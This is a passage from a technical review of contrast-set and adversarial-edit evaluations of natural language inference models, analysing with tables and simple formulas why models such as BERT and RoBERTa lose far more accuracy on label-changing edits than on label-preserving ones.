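If each edit had a separate effect, adding a cleft or a passive to a tense mismatch should lower the score slightly. With a future premise, the addition made almost no difference, because the score could hardly fall further. With a past premise, the scores fell by 8 to 9 points, but differences of that size could be chance in sets this small. The combined sets also contain partly different pairs, because LIT can't apply every combination to every sentence.

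### Why one tense mismatch is easier than the other

RoBERTa-large correctly labeled 42% of the pairs with a past premise and a future hypothesis, but only 5% of those with a future premise and a past hypothesis. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and Li and colleagues don't explain it. There is also some doubt about which score belongs to which edit, because the paper's text and its table of examples define the abbreviations "f;p" and "p;f" in opposite ways. The results above follow the examples, which match the notation for "may", where the letter for the premise comes first.

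If that reading is correct, the model did better when the hypothesis was about the future. Crowd workers who needed a neutral sentence may often have written what somebody was going to do next, so a model could have learned to associate "will" in a hypothesis with neutral. It would then get some of these pairs right without comparing the tenses. Nobody has tested this explanation on LIT's data, but a hypothesis-only model would be enough to do so.

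### What the consistency figures measure

Li and colleagues also report consistency for each edit, which they define as giving the same answer before and after. This measure makes sense for clefts and passives, which keep the label, but for an edit that changes the label it would reward a model for missing the change. RoBERTa-large missed nearly all of these changes, so it should have scored high, but its reported consistency with a future premise is 4.98%.

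The reported consistency figures can't follow the stated definition, under which a model is consistent when it gives the same answer before and after the edit. Li and colleagues trained a second RoBERTa-large on edited pairs as well as the ordinary data. In the test with a future premise, it got 93.67% of the originals and 99.10% of the edited pairs right. The correct answer was never neutral before the edit and always neutral after it, so the model could give the same answer twice only if at least one of the two was wrong. That could happen in at most 6.33% + 0.90%, or about 7%, of the pairs, but the model's reported consistency is 92.76%.

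The figures do fit a different measure, the share of pairs on which the model is either right both times or wrong both times. The clearest example is the smallest SNLI set, which has 37 pairs. RoBERTa-large got 35 of the originals right and none of the edited versions, so it was wrong both times on two pairs. Two out of 37 is 5.41%, the consistency the paper reports. Contrast consistency would be zero, because it counts only pairs the model gets right both times.

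On this reading, the contrast consistency follows from the published numbers. Let a be the accuracy on the originals, b the accuracy on the edited pairs, r the share right both times and s the reported consistency. The share wrong both times is 1 − a − b + r, so

s = 1 − a − b + 2r, and therefore r = (s + a + b − 1) / 2

The table shows RoBERTa-large's results on MNLI, in percent. The last column is a × b, the value expected if errors were independent.

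| Edit | Reported consistency (s) | Contrast consistency (r) | Product (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| it-cleft | 91.0 | 84.0 | 78.2 |
| passive | 94.0 | 90.1 | 86.7 |
| "may" in the premise | 10.2 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| future premise, past hypothesis | 5.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| past premise, future hypothesis | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

Contrast consistency is above the product for both label-preserving edits and below it for all three label-changing ones. A model that tends to repeat its answer would produce this pattern, because a repeated answer is either right twice or wrong twice when the label stays the same, but can't be right both times when the label changes.

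For the future premise, RoBERTa-large labeled 206 of the 221 originals correctly, but only 4 of those 206 after the edit. Of the 15 originals it had mislabeled, it got 8 right after the edit. It had most likely already called those 8 pairs neutral, which was wrong before the edit and right after it. If so, two thirds of its 12 correct answers on the edited pairs were old errors. With "may", it was right on 9% of the pairs it had labeled correctly before the edit and 77% of those it had labeled incorrectly. The paper doesn't list the individual answers, so a few of the errors could be switches between entailment and contradiction, but the edits give no reason to expect that.

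### How far a fifth of the data can stand for the rest

LIT could edit about a fifth of the pairs (21.0% in MNLI and 19.7% in SNLI), and these may not be typical of the rest. Li and colleagues explain in the notes to their published code and data, *LIT auto gen contrast set*, that sentences are missing because the parser couldn't handle parts of them. The grammar fails more often on complicated sentences, so the remaining pairs are probably simpler than average. RoBERTa-large scored 91% to 95% on the originals of these pairs, compared with 90% on the whole development set. The losses may differ on long or complicated sentences, though it is hard to see why models would handle "may" better there.

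Each edit also works only on certain sentences. A passive requires a verb with an object, and the tense rule requires a sentence in the present tense. That left 221 and 262 pairs for the two tense mismatches, about 2% to 3% of the development set. The 5.43% for a future premise is 12 pairs out of 221, and with so small a sample the true rate could be about 3% to 9%. For a past premise, the range is about 36% to 48%. Both ranges are far from the scores on clefts and passives. However, Li and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, so they did not measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

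A more serious limitation is that all the label-changing edits change the label to neutral. The models might struggle specifically with withholding judgment, or with "may" and tense, rather than with label changes in general. Later work suggests that such difficulties exist. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) tested seven small open chat models on pairs like "The carpenter was building a gazebo" and "The carpenter built a gazebo." The label is neutral, because the carpenter may never have finished. Six of the seven models got at most 6% of these pairs right, although all seven almost always correctly inferred that somebody who "was running" also "ran". Words like "might" and "probably" also remain hard for many newer models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) scored 29 models,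 most of them open-weight, by the lower of their accuracies on "yes" questions and "no" questions, and only nine scored above chance.

But models also lose more on label-changing edits when neither the old nor the new label is neutral. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) edited hypotheses about tables of facts so that the label either stayed the same or switched between entailment and contradiction. For example, one table lists an album's release date as March 1979. The hypothesis that the album came out towards the end of 1979 is false, and it stays false if the year is changed to 1989, but adding "not" makes it true. Label-preserving edits had little effect on a RoBERTa-large model that was given the table. Label-changing edits lowered scores on test items by about 25 points, averaged over this model and one that was given only the hypothesis.

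In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) edited hypotheses from MNLI and a smaller NLI dataset by hand, again switching between entailment and contradiction. They had trained RoBERTa-large on 200 examples, using a template that turns each pair into a sentence with a blank to fill in. Its accuracy held up fairly well on label-preserving edits and fell much more on label-changing ones. A version with automatically generated templates lost less accuracy, which Ishibashi and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. On MNLI, though, that version's accuracy was only 37.7% before any edits, which left very little room for it to fall.

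The direction of the gap therefore doesn't depend on LIT's grammar rules or on the neutral label. Its size may well depend on them, since Gupta and colleagues' 25-point figure is far smaller than the 76 points RoBERTa-large lost when LIT inserted "may".

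## Do other tests of inference models show the same pattern?

LIT found a wide gap between label-changing and label-preserving edits, but its edits came from one program with a handful of rules, so the gap might reflect those rules more than NLI models. Other researchers have swapped single words, changed word order or had people rewrite whole sentences. Most of these studies were published between 2018 and 2022 and tested models that are now several generations old, but their scores can still show whether the gap depends on how the edits are made.

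### Replacing a single word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, made 8,193 pairs by copying premises from the SNLI training data and replacing one word in each copy to form the hypothesis. Because a sentence entails itself, a synonym keeps the entailment, while a word with an incompatible meaning produces a contradiction. For example, a very sad girl is also "very unhappy", but a man holding a saxophone is not holding an electric guitar, provided both sentences describe the same scene. Every replacement word also occurs in the training data, and three crowd workers checked each pair. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1% on these pairs, compared with 87.7% on SNLI itself.

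The table shows percent accuracy for four neural networks trained on SNLI. The last one, KIM, could also use word relations from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The paper reports accuracy for the whole test and for each type of word, and the last column is calculated from those figures. Almost all the pairs in that column are contradictions.

| Model | SNLI test | Synonyms (894 pairs) | All other replacements (7,299 pairs) |
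|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 97.5 | 46 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 99.7 | 61 |
| Residual encoder | 86.0 | 86.1 | 59 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 92.1 | 82 |

The first three models did at least as well on synonyms as on SNLI, and 27 to 51 points worse on the other replacements. They may have done well on synonyms without having learned them. A simple program that looked up each word pair in WordNet got only 70.5% of the synonyms right, and Glockner and colleagues suspect that the neural networks beat it because they answer "entailment" when two sentences share nearly all their words.

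Missing knowledge explains part of the loss. ESIM recognized 96.1% of the contradictions between colors, which are common in photo captions, but only 21.0% of those between ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th". It got 40.2% of the pairs right when no contradiction in the training data had the same two words in the same places, and 98.5% when a hundred or more did. KIM, which didn't have to learn every word pair from examples, scored only about 10 points lower on the other replacements than on synonyms. But when these models lacked the knowledge, they mostly chose entailment, the label that suits near-identical sentences.

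### Keeping the words and changing who did what

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test that needs almost no word knowledge. It has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and every word of each hypothesis also occurs in its premise. Half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. Some templates differ from each other as little as an original item and its edit would, although the pairs are not edits of existing items.

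BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it labeled about 97% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 12% of the non-entailed pairs. HANS counts "neutral" and "contradiction" as the same answer, so guessing would have got half of each group right. The gap was widest on passives like the earlier sentences about the actor and the judge, where BERT got every pair right when the hypothesis followed and every pair wrong when it didn't.

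The non-entailed pairs in HANS aren't harder for people than the entailed ones. Crowd workers got 77% of the non-entailed pairs right and 75% of the entailed pairs. They found HANS harder than MNLI overall, but their errors weren't biased toward either answer.

The size of the gap depends a lot on the test's design. McCoy and colleagues chose pairs on which one shortcut always gives the answer "entailment", so a model that always followed it would score 100% on one half and 0% on the other. BERT did not always follow the shortcut. On pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", it rejected the hypothesis 39% of the time. It also rejected half of the hypotheses that repeat a clause introduced by words like "if" or "unless".

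### Rewriting only the premise

HANS targets the words that two sentences share. Edits to the premise alone test for cues in the hypothesis.

For each SNLI pair they edited, Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers wrote two new premises for the original hypothesis and two new hypotheses for the original premise, in each case one for each of the other two labels. The test data contain 800 pairs of each kind. BERT, trained on the full SNLI training data, scored 90.4% on the original pairs, 74.3% on the pairs with a new hypothesis and 54.3% on the pairs with a new premise. Accuracy fell more with new premises, which leave the old cues in the hypothesis in place.

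Those old cues mislead a hypothesis-only model. It scored 69.0% on the originals, 53.2% with new hypotheses and 15.4% with new premises, and the last figure is less than half of what guessing would achieve. Because the model never sees the premise, it gives the same answer to an original and to both of its premise edits. That answer is wrong for both edits when it is right for the original, and right for one of the two otherwise. The model should therefore get (100 − 69.0) / 2 = 15.5% of the edited pairs right, very close to its actual score.

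The same calculation shows that BERT did better than its 36-point loss suggests. If BERT had always repeated its original answer, it would have scored (100 − 90.4) / 2 = 4.8%. It scored 54.3%, so it must have switched to the correct new label on about half of the edited pairs. In LIT's tests with "may", models switched correctly on only a small fraction of pairs. Some of BERT's remaining errors may also be due to doubtful labels. When other researchers had people relabel a sample of these crowd edits, the majority rejected about one intended label in six.

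Training BERT on more data from the same source made it much more accurate on both the originals and the new premises, but the gap between the two scores grew. With 1,670 training pairs, it scored 72.2% on the originals and 39.7% on the new premises, a gap of 32.5 points. With 500,000 pairs, the gap was 36.1 points.

Srikanth and Rudinger used a similar design and got the strongest evidence that such models do use the premise. They started from SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words model had labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain a cue. One researcher rewrote the premises, and the other labeled the results without seeing the old or the intended label. There were 50 pairs for each of the six possible label changes. The table gives the percent accuracy of RoBERTa-base trained on ordinary SNLI data.

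| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

RoBERTa averaged 73%, while a bag-of-words model that saw both sentences scored 16% on the same pairs. RoBERTa therefore followed the new premise most of the time, even though the items were chosen because their old label was easy to guess. So a model trained on SNLI does not simply learn the give-away words and ignore the rest.

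In a second set of 300 edits, the model had to decide whether an additional sentence makes an uncertain hypothesis more or less likely. The researchers kept the additional sentence and edited the hypothesis to reverse the answer. RoBERTa got about 75% of these right, compared with 82% on the ordinary test for that task. This is one of the smallest drops on label-changing edits in these studies.

RoBERTa still lost accuracy on the SNLI edits. It scored 91% on the whole SNLI test, and probably more on the originals of these 300 pairs, which were easy, so the loss is at least 18 points. Doubtful labels may account for some of it. The two researchers' labels had a kappa of 0.78, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. With three equally common labels, that means they agreed on about 85% of the pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy was above 70% for only five of the six label changes, although Srikanth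 and Rudinger describe it as consistently above 70%. When a neutral pair became an entailment, RoBERTa got 21 of 50 right, a shortfall too large to put down to chance.

RoBERTa may have done so much better on new premises than BERT partly because it is the stronger model and partly because the edits were different. Kaushik and colleagues told their workers to avoid unnecessary changes, while Srikanth and Rudinger sometimes changed a lot. In one of their examples, the premise changes from a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding it across the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis about riding an ox in a desert true. An edit like that gives a model several new words to base its prediction on.

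In 2025, Román Jaimes used language models to make the edits. The originals are SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain a strong cue, such as "nobody is" or "is sleeping". GPT-5 mini changed each premise slightly to produce a new label, and two language models had to approve each result. The test has 468 originals with one edit each. ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, scored 89.4% on the ordinary validation data and 81.6% on this test, with a contrast consistency of 63.5%.

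Most of the 18-point difference between accuracy and consistency, which Román Jaimes takes as a sign that the model is often right for the wrong reasons, would appear even in a model without any shortcuts. If errors on the two halves of a pair were independent, a model with 81.6% accuracy would have a consistency of about 0.816², or 66.6%, which is 15 points lower.

The other three points are more informative, because consistency was almost as low as it could be. With an accuracy of 81.6% over both halves, the minimum consistency is 2 × 81.6 − 100 = 63.2%. The model was therefore wrong on both halves of only one or two of the 468 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced about 16. On 36% of the pairs it was right exactly once. This would be expected if the model sometimes gave the answer that the hypothesis suggests for both premises, since that answer usually fits one of them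 and can never fit both.

The accuracy of 81.6% also overstates how well ELECTRA-small handled the edits, since half of the items are unedited originals. If it got 89.4% of the originals right, it got only 73.8% of the edits right. These originals contain strong cues, so its score on them was probably higher than 89.4%, and its score on the edits lower than 73.8%.

A hypothesis-only model scored 49.3%, which is almost the highest score possible. Because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes, such a model's accuracy can't exceed 50% and its consistency must be zero. Román Jaimes compares the 49.3% with the 41.7% that a model would get by always giving the most common label, but the 50% maximum is a better comparison.

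This test may penalize models unfairly because, under the prompt's instructions, the judges had to treat the new premise as a complete description of the scene, so anything it leaves out is absent. By that rule, "An older man raises his eyebrows in surprise" entails that the man has no glasses. Most people would call the pair neutral, and so might a model trained on SNLI's labels.

### The same edit with and without a new answer

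In most of these comparisons, the edits that change the label differ in kind from those that keep it. Antonyms, for example, might just be harder to handle than synonyms. A better comparison would use one kind of edit that changes the label in some cases and not in others.

*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) is a related test, although its task is reading comprehension. Crowd workers chose Wikipedia passages that contain a negation and wrote questions about what the negation implies. They also edited each passage in three ways: paraphrasing the negated statement, removing the negation, and changing its scope, meaning what the negation applies to. One passage reports that both the sale and the transport of alcohol became illegal during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak. After the scope edit, only the sale is illegal, which would change the answer to a question about transport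 but not to one about sales.

The best model, UnifiedQA-v2-3B, was trained on this dataset, including its edited passages. Ravichander and colleagues looked at the questions it had answered correctly for the original passage. After a scope edit, it was right on 91.0% of those whose answer stayed the same and 63.2% of those whose answer changed. Its error rate was therefore about four times as high when the answer changed, even though the kind of edit was the same.

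The edits that can change the answer were also somewhat harder for people. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly for both the original passage and one edited version.

| Edit | UnifiedQA-v2-3B | People |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 72.8 | 93.7 |
| Changed scope | 55.7 | 86.5 |
| Negation removed | 57.2 | 88.2 |

People scored 5 to 7 points lower on the other two edits than on paraphrases, while the model scored 16 to 17 points lower. Greater difficulty may therefore explain part of the model's drop, but probably less than half.

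### A large loss on synonyms

The main counterexample is Sanwal's *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (2024), in which every edit was supposed to keep the label. Sanwal used WordNet to replace verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms. ELECTRA-small's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 72.5%, about as much as RoBERTa's fell on Srikanth and Rudinger's label-changing edits.

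WordNet lists words that can mean the same in some context, and a program that picks from the list doesn't know which context it has. The paper prints four examples that the model got wrong:

- The premise shows a man talking on a cellphone, and "talks" in the hypothesis becomes "babbles". The model changed its answer from entailment to neutral, which is reasonable, since people can talk without babbling.
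- A woman is painting a picture of a flag, and the hypothesis changes from "The woman is sewing" to "The woman is a tailor." The model again answered "neutral". The official label is still contradiction, but a tailor can paint.
- In a hypothesis about two children who are unhappy with their presents, "small" becomes "minor" and "unhappy" becomes "dejected". The pair is still neutral, and the model wrongly answered "entailment".
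- A woman in a plaid shirt "smiling" becomes a woman in a tartan shirt "grin". The entailment survives but the grammar doesn't, and the model answered "neutral".

In the first two cases, the model's answer is better than the official one. Sanwal checked the edited sentences for grammar and coherence but doesn't report checking the labels. If 19% of the replacements had changed the correct label, the model's score would fall to 72.5% even if it gave the correct new answer to all of those and was as accurate as before on the rest. Four published examples can't show how common such cases are, but they are enough reason not to treat the 17-point loss as a loss on label-preserving edits.

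Studies with more careful rewording found smaller effects. Verma, Lal and Van Durme (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, tested models on 1,126 pairs of original and paraphrased examples. The models changed their answer on 8% to 16% of the pairs. Accuracy fell by at most that much, and probably by less, because some of the changes may have corrected mistakes. However, *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024) describes models that gave inconsistent answers even when they had classified the new hypothesis as equivalent to the old one.

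Synonyms change a model's answer more often when someone searches for ones that will. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, attacked BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the model changed its answer. The antonym attack could replace only one word and succeeded if the model kept its answer. The synonym attack succeeded on 37% of the pairs for BERT and 31% for RoBERTa, and the antonym attack on 57% and 56%. Like all rates for adversarial examples, these overstate how often the models would fail on ordinary edits. The attacks also assumed that synonyms preserve the correct label and antonyms change it, but one "synonym" turned "have continued" into "have incessant".

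Chen, Ji and Evans then used a training method that makes a model's answers more stable when synonyms replace the original words. For RoBERTa, the attack success rate fell to 10% for synonym attacks but rose to 67% for antonym attacks. A model can therefore get better at keeping its answer when only the wording changes while getting worse at changing its answer when the meaning changes.

### Label-preserving edits that mislead

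Some edits lower accuracy without changing the label, even when the labels are reliable. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) compared several types of edit on the same six models, all trained on MNLI. The antonym test replaces a noun or adjective in a sentence with its opposite and pairs the result with the original, so that "I love the Cinderella story" contradicts "I hate the Cinderella story." The other tests edit an existing pair without changing its label. The table shows the six models' average accuracy on matched data.

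| Test | Correct label | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | – | 70.5 |
| Spelling error in the hypothesis | unchanged | 61.6 |
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | unchanged | 53.3 |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | unchanged | 52.8 |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | unchanged | 47.2 |
| One word replaced by its antonym | contradiction | 16.2 |

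Antonyms lowered the models' accuracy by far the most, to well below the 33% that guessing would give. On average, 86% of the models' errors on these pairs were "entailment" predictions. Annotators accepted the intended label for 86 of 100 sampled antonym pairs, so bad labels can explain only a small part of the low accuracy.

But the models also lost 17 to 23 points when the researchers added a statement that is true whatever the premise says. People's labels still matched the official ones for 91% of the pairs with "and true is true" in the hypothesis. Naik and colleagues attribute the models' loss to word overlap. The added words occur in only one of the two sentences, so the sentences look less alike, and the models' errors shifted toward "neutral". This happened even with "and false is not true", although the researchers had expected its "not" to push models toward "contradiction". They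 found no increase in contradiction errors.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, planted misleading cues on purpose. They wrote a program that learns recurring patterns in pairs of sentences and ranks them by how much they reveal about the label. Besides the general words and added adjectives that point to entailment and neutral in SNLI, it found that opposites such as "black" and "white" point to contradiction. The researchers then edited validation pairs so that each had one of these patterns but a different correct label:

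- In neutral or contradictory pairs, they replaced the subject of the hypothesis with a more general word, which leaves the label as it was. BERT switched to "entailment" in 21.8% of the sets.
- In contradictory pairs, they added an adjective to the subject, as in "A sad man is taking photos of a wedding." The label again stays the same, but BERT switched to "neutral" in 45.6% of the sets.
- In entailed or neutral pairs, they gave one object an adjective opposite to that of another, as with black dogs in the premise and a white ball in the hypothesis. The correct label afterwards is neutral, and BERT answered "contradiction" in 71.1% of the sets.

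Only the last edit can change the label, and only if the original pair was an entailment. All three rates exclude sets whose original pair BERT mislabeled. They count a set as a failure if BERT gave the misleading answer on any of its edits, so they are higher than the error rate for a single edit. Even so, failing on a quarter to a half of the sets is a lot for edits that don't change the label.

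How much accuracy a model loses therefore depends both on whether the edit changes the label and on whether the surface cues still agree with the correct label afterward. Cues that survive a small edit usually still point to the original label, which is wrong if the edit changed the label. In every study here that tested both kinds of edit, models did worse on label-changing edits, but the difference was smaller when the label-preserving edits also disturbed a cue.

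Misleading cues are also a problem in unedited pairs. Friedman and colleagues took the SNLI validation pairs in which the hypothesis adds an adjective and divided them by label. BERT scored 94.4% when the label was neutral, as the added adjective suggests, and 69.2% when it wasn't. For pairs with opposite verbs, such as "standing" and "sitting", it scored 99.4% when the label fit the pattern and 55.6% when it didn't. The 55.6% figure probably comes from fewer than twenty pairs, because SNLI contains so few exceptions to that pattern.

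## Why do shortcuts fail on label-changing edits?

A model that treats "no" in a hypothesis as a sign of contradiction gives the same answer before and after any edit that leaves the "no" in place. If its original answer was correct, that answer will still be correct after an edit that preserves the label, but wrong after an edit that changes it.

### Two labels and one cue

Suppose there are only two labels. On a share k of the items, the model follows a cue and ignores everything else. On those items, the cue points to the correct label of the original with probability g. On all other items, the model reads both sentences and is right with probability q. Its accuracy on the originals is

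kg + (1 − k)q

An edit that preserves both the label and the cue leaves this unchanged. If the edit changes the label, the cue is now wrong wherever it was right and right wherever it was wrong, so the accuracy is

k(1 − g) + (1 − k)q

Under these assumptions, the difference between the two is k(2g − 1), which depends on how much the model relies on the cue and how reliable the cue is, but not on how well the model reads (q).

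With k = 0.6, g = 0.9 and q = 0.95, the model gets 54% + 38% = 92% of the original pairs right, but 6% + 38% = 44% of the pairs right after a label-changing edit. The table varies k and holds g and q fixed.

| Share of items on which the model follows the cue (k) | Originals and label-preserving edits | Label-changing edits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 93.5% | 69.5% | 24 |
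| 0.6 | 92% | 44% | 48 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 80 |

A model that ignores the cue and a model that relies only on the cue differ by 5 points on the original examples and by 85 points on the label-changing edits.

The same assumptions explain the pattern in RoBERTa-large's contrast consistency in LIT's results. If k = 0.6, each set has one edit and reading errors are independent, consistency is 90% for label-preserving edits, above the product of the two accuracies (85%). For label-changing edits, consistency is 36%, below the product (40%).

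Real edits don't always meet these assumptions, the first of which is that the cue survives. When Kaushik and colleagues counted the words that crowd workers inserted into SNLI hypotheses, "no" was among the most frequent in edits from entailment to contradiction, and "outside" in edits from contradiction to entailment. Both words are cues for the new label, so a model that relies on them would switch to the correct answer without using the premise. This helps explain why the hypothesis-only model did so much better on new hypotheses than on new premises.

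The second assumption is that when the model doesn't follow cues, it is as accurate on edited pairs as on originals. That is doubtful for LIT's "may" edit, on which RoBERTa-large scored 15%. If its accuracy without cues had still been 95%, it would have had to follow cues on at least 84% of the pairs to score that low. More likely, it also had trouble with "may" itself. The formula also assumes that the official labels are correct.

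### What a third label changes

If there are three labels and edits change the original label to each of the other two equally often, the cue predicts the right label for (1 − g)/2 of the edited pairs, and the gap becomes k(3g − 1)/2. In the example above, accuracy on label-changing edits falls from 44% to 41%.

With k = 1, this is the calculation that closely matched the hypothesis-only model's score on new premises. It also works for a second hypothesis-only model, which Kaushik and colleagues trained on just 8,300 SNLI pairs. That model scored 60.2% on the originals, so the calculation predicts 19.9% on the new premises, and the model scored 20.5%.

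The formula limits how often BERT, which takes both sentences as input, can have relied on the hypothesis alone. BERT scored 90.4% on the originals and 54.3% on the new premises. If cues in the hypothesis caused the entire loss, BERT must have followed them on 36% to 51% of the pairs. A smaller share couldn't produce such a large loss, and a larger one would have caused more errors on the originals than BERT made. The cues would also have had to be right at least 81% of the time on those pairs, whereas the hypothesis-only model was right on 69% of all pairs. BERT would therefore have followed cues mainly where they were strong and used the premise elsewhere. If doubtful labels or harder sentences caused part of the loss, both limits on the share would be lower.

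### Two opposite faults

The model in this calculation misses edits that change the correct label, a fault usually called undersensitivity, which label-changing edits test for. A model can also change its answer when the correct label stays the same, for instance by no longer predicting entailment when "field" becomes "meadow". This is usually called oversensitivity, and label-preserving edits test for it. A model that never changed its answer would be right on every label-preserving edit of an item it had got right.

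Early work on adversarial examples dealt mostly with oversensitive image classifiers, which could change their answer after tiny changes to a picture. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) pointed out that reading comprehension models fail for the opposite reason, because they don't respond to small changes that completely alter what a sentence means.

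Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave the two faults formal definitions. Let D(x) be the model's answer for an item x, and o(x) the answer of an oracle, such as a careful human judge. For an edited item x*, the model is

- too sensitive if o(x*) = o(x) but D(x*) ≠ D(x)
- too invariant if o(x*) ≠ o(x) but D(x*) = D(x)

The same wrong answer can mean that a model missed a change in meaning or overreacted to a synonym, depending on the original item. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" when the premise describes an older man without glasses and the hypothesis is "The man has no glasses." If the man wore glasses in the original premise, the model missed an edit that changed the label from contradiction to entailment. If the original premise described an elderly man without glasses, and the model labeled that pair correctly,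 it overreacted to the change from "elderly" to "older."

To show how much a classifier can ignore, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image network that can also run in reverse. They combined the network's class scores for one picture with the rest of its internal values for another, then ran it backward to produce a new picture. The new picture looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes.

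Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in training. A model can reduce it by predicting the label from any features that work, so training doesn't push the model to use every feature that matters. In SNLI, the word "Nobody" is enough to predict contradiction, so learning how such hypotheses relate to their premises would barely reduce the error.

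*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) tests for this fault in a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage. One passage tells how the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, BERT answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When "Fort Caroline" was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, the probability rose to 99%.

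Their program searched for such cases by swapping names for others of the same type, and counted a success only if BERT gave the same answer with a higher probability than before. With the largest search budget in their main comparison, it succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer. The researchers read 100 of the altered questions and judged that 84 were well formed and called for a different answer or none. BERT was also less accurate on the original versions of the questions where the search succeeded, getting 56.4% exactly right compared with 73.0% overall, which suggests that the fault isn't confined to artificial questions. A success requires only one bad substitution, so 54.7% is not the error rate on a typical edit.

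In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen and colleagues call an NLI model's error "fickle" if an edit changes the prediction but not the correct label, and "obstinate" if it changes the correct label but not the prediction. In one obstinate example, the premise says that employers are still driving. BERT was 99.3% sure that this entails a hypothesis about employers continuing to operate motor vehicles, and 99.5% sure after an edit changed "employers" to "employee".

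Their attacks on a BERT model trained on SNLI succeeded on 27.5% of the pairs with synonyms and 69.9% of those with antonyms, although the model's ordinary accuracy was 90.8%. Training with random synonym swaps cut the synonym rate to 4.2% but raised the antonym rate slightly, to 72.1%. The antonym rate rose more on MNLI, but the success rate of attacks that add or remove a negation did not increase significantly there. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports a similar effect in image classifiers, which became more likely to miss real changes of class when trained to withstand small perturbations.

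Such training can backfire because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on the label. Replacing six words with synonyms may leave the label unchanged, while replacing one word with its antonym reverses it. A model that learns to give the same answer for every edit within a certain distance of the original will also give that answer for the antonym version. Both faults can be reduced together, however. When Chen and colleagues also trained BERT to represent synonym versions as similar to the original and antonym versions as different from it, the success rates on SNLI fell to 15.5% for synonyms and 44.2% for antonyms, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

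### How biased writing ties a word to a label

A model can follow a cue only if the training data contain it. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of biased writing to explain where cues come from and why they persist. They start from an ideal dataset with two labels in which no single word predicts the label, so a word such as "sleeping" occurs equally often with both.

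Now imagine a writer who draws pairs from this ideal source. Whenever "sleeping" turns up with one of the labels, say "not contradiction", the writer throws the pair away with probability r and draws another. All the "sleeping" pairs with the label "contradiction" survive, but only a share 1 − r of the others. Among the surviving pairs with this word, the share of contradictions is

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

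Without bias, r is 0 and the share is 50%. The share rises to 67% if the writer rejects half of the unwanted pairs and to 91% if the writer rejects 90% of them. With three labels and the same rejection rate for both unwanted ones, the formula becomes 1/(3 − 2r). The 88% share of contradiction for "sleeping" in SNLI then corresponds to an r of about 0.93. Gardner and colleagues mean the process only as an approximation of the result and don't claim that people write this way.

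Collecting more data the same way leaves the bias in place, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs. More data only brings the observed share closer to the biased value. With r = 0.5, the observed share typically falls within about 5 points of 67% for 100 pairs that contain the word, and within about half a point for 10,000. A larger dataset therefore makes weak biases easier to tell from chance, for a researcher and presumably for a model. Adding writers helps to the extent that their biases differ and cancel out, but not where the same instructions give them all the same habits.

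Gardner and colleagues looked for weak biases in SNLI by testing whether each of its 28,000 words was associated with a label more strongly than chance would produce at that word's frequency. Besides the words already known to predict a label, they found many common words with only a slight association, such as "for" and "to" with neutral and "there" and "near" with entailment. Far fewer words passed the test when it was run on a random quarter of the training data.

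They then checked whether ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, had learned these links from SNLI. They gave it a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words that had the strongest statistical link to it and the 50 that had the weakest. The strongly linked words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect in ordinary sentences could differ.

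Gardner and colleagues found similar links in the parsing data, where results on the 2020 contrast set had suggested that the parser made little use of the words after the preposition. Many of the verb-preposition pairs in that set occur mostly with one attachment in the training data, so a parser that had learned this pattern would repeat its answer when an edit changed only the end of the sentence. Some of these links reflect real grammar, however. For example, an "of" phrase after "have" almost never attaches to the verb.

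### Why the training data don't correct the model

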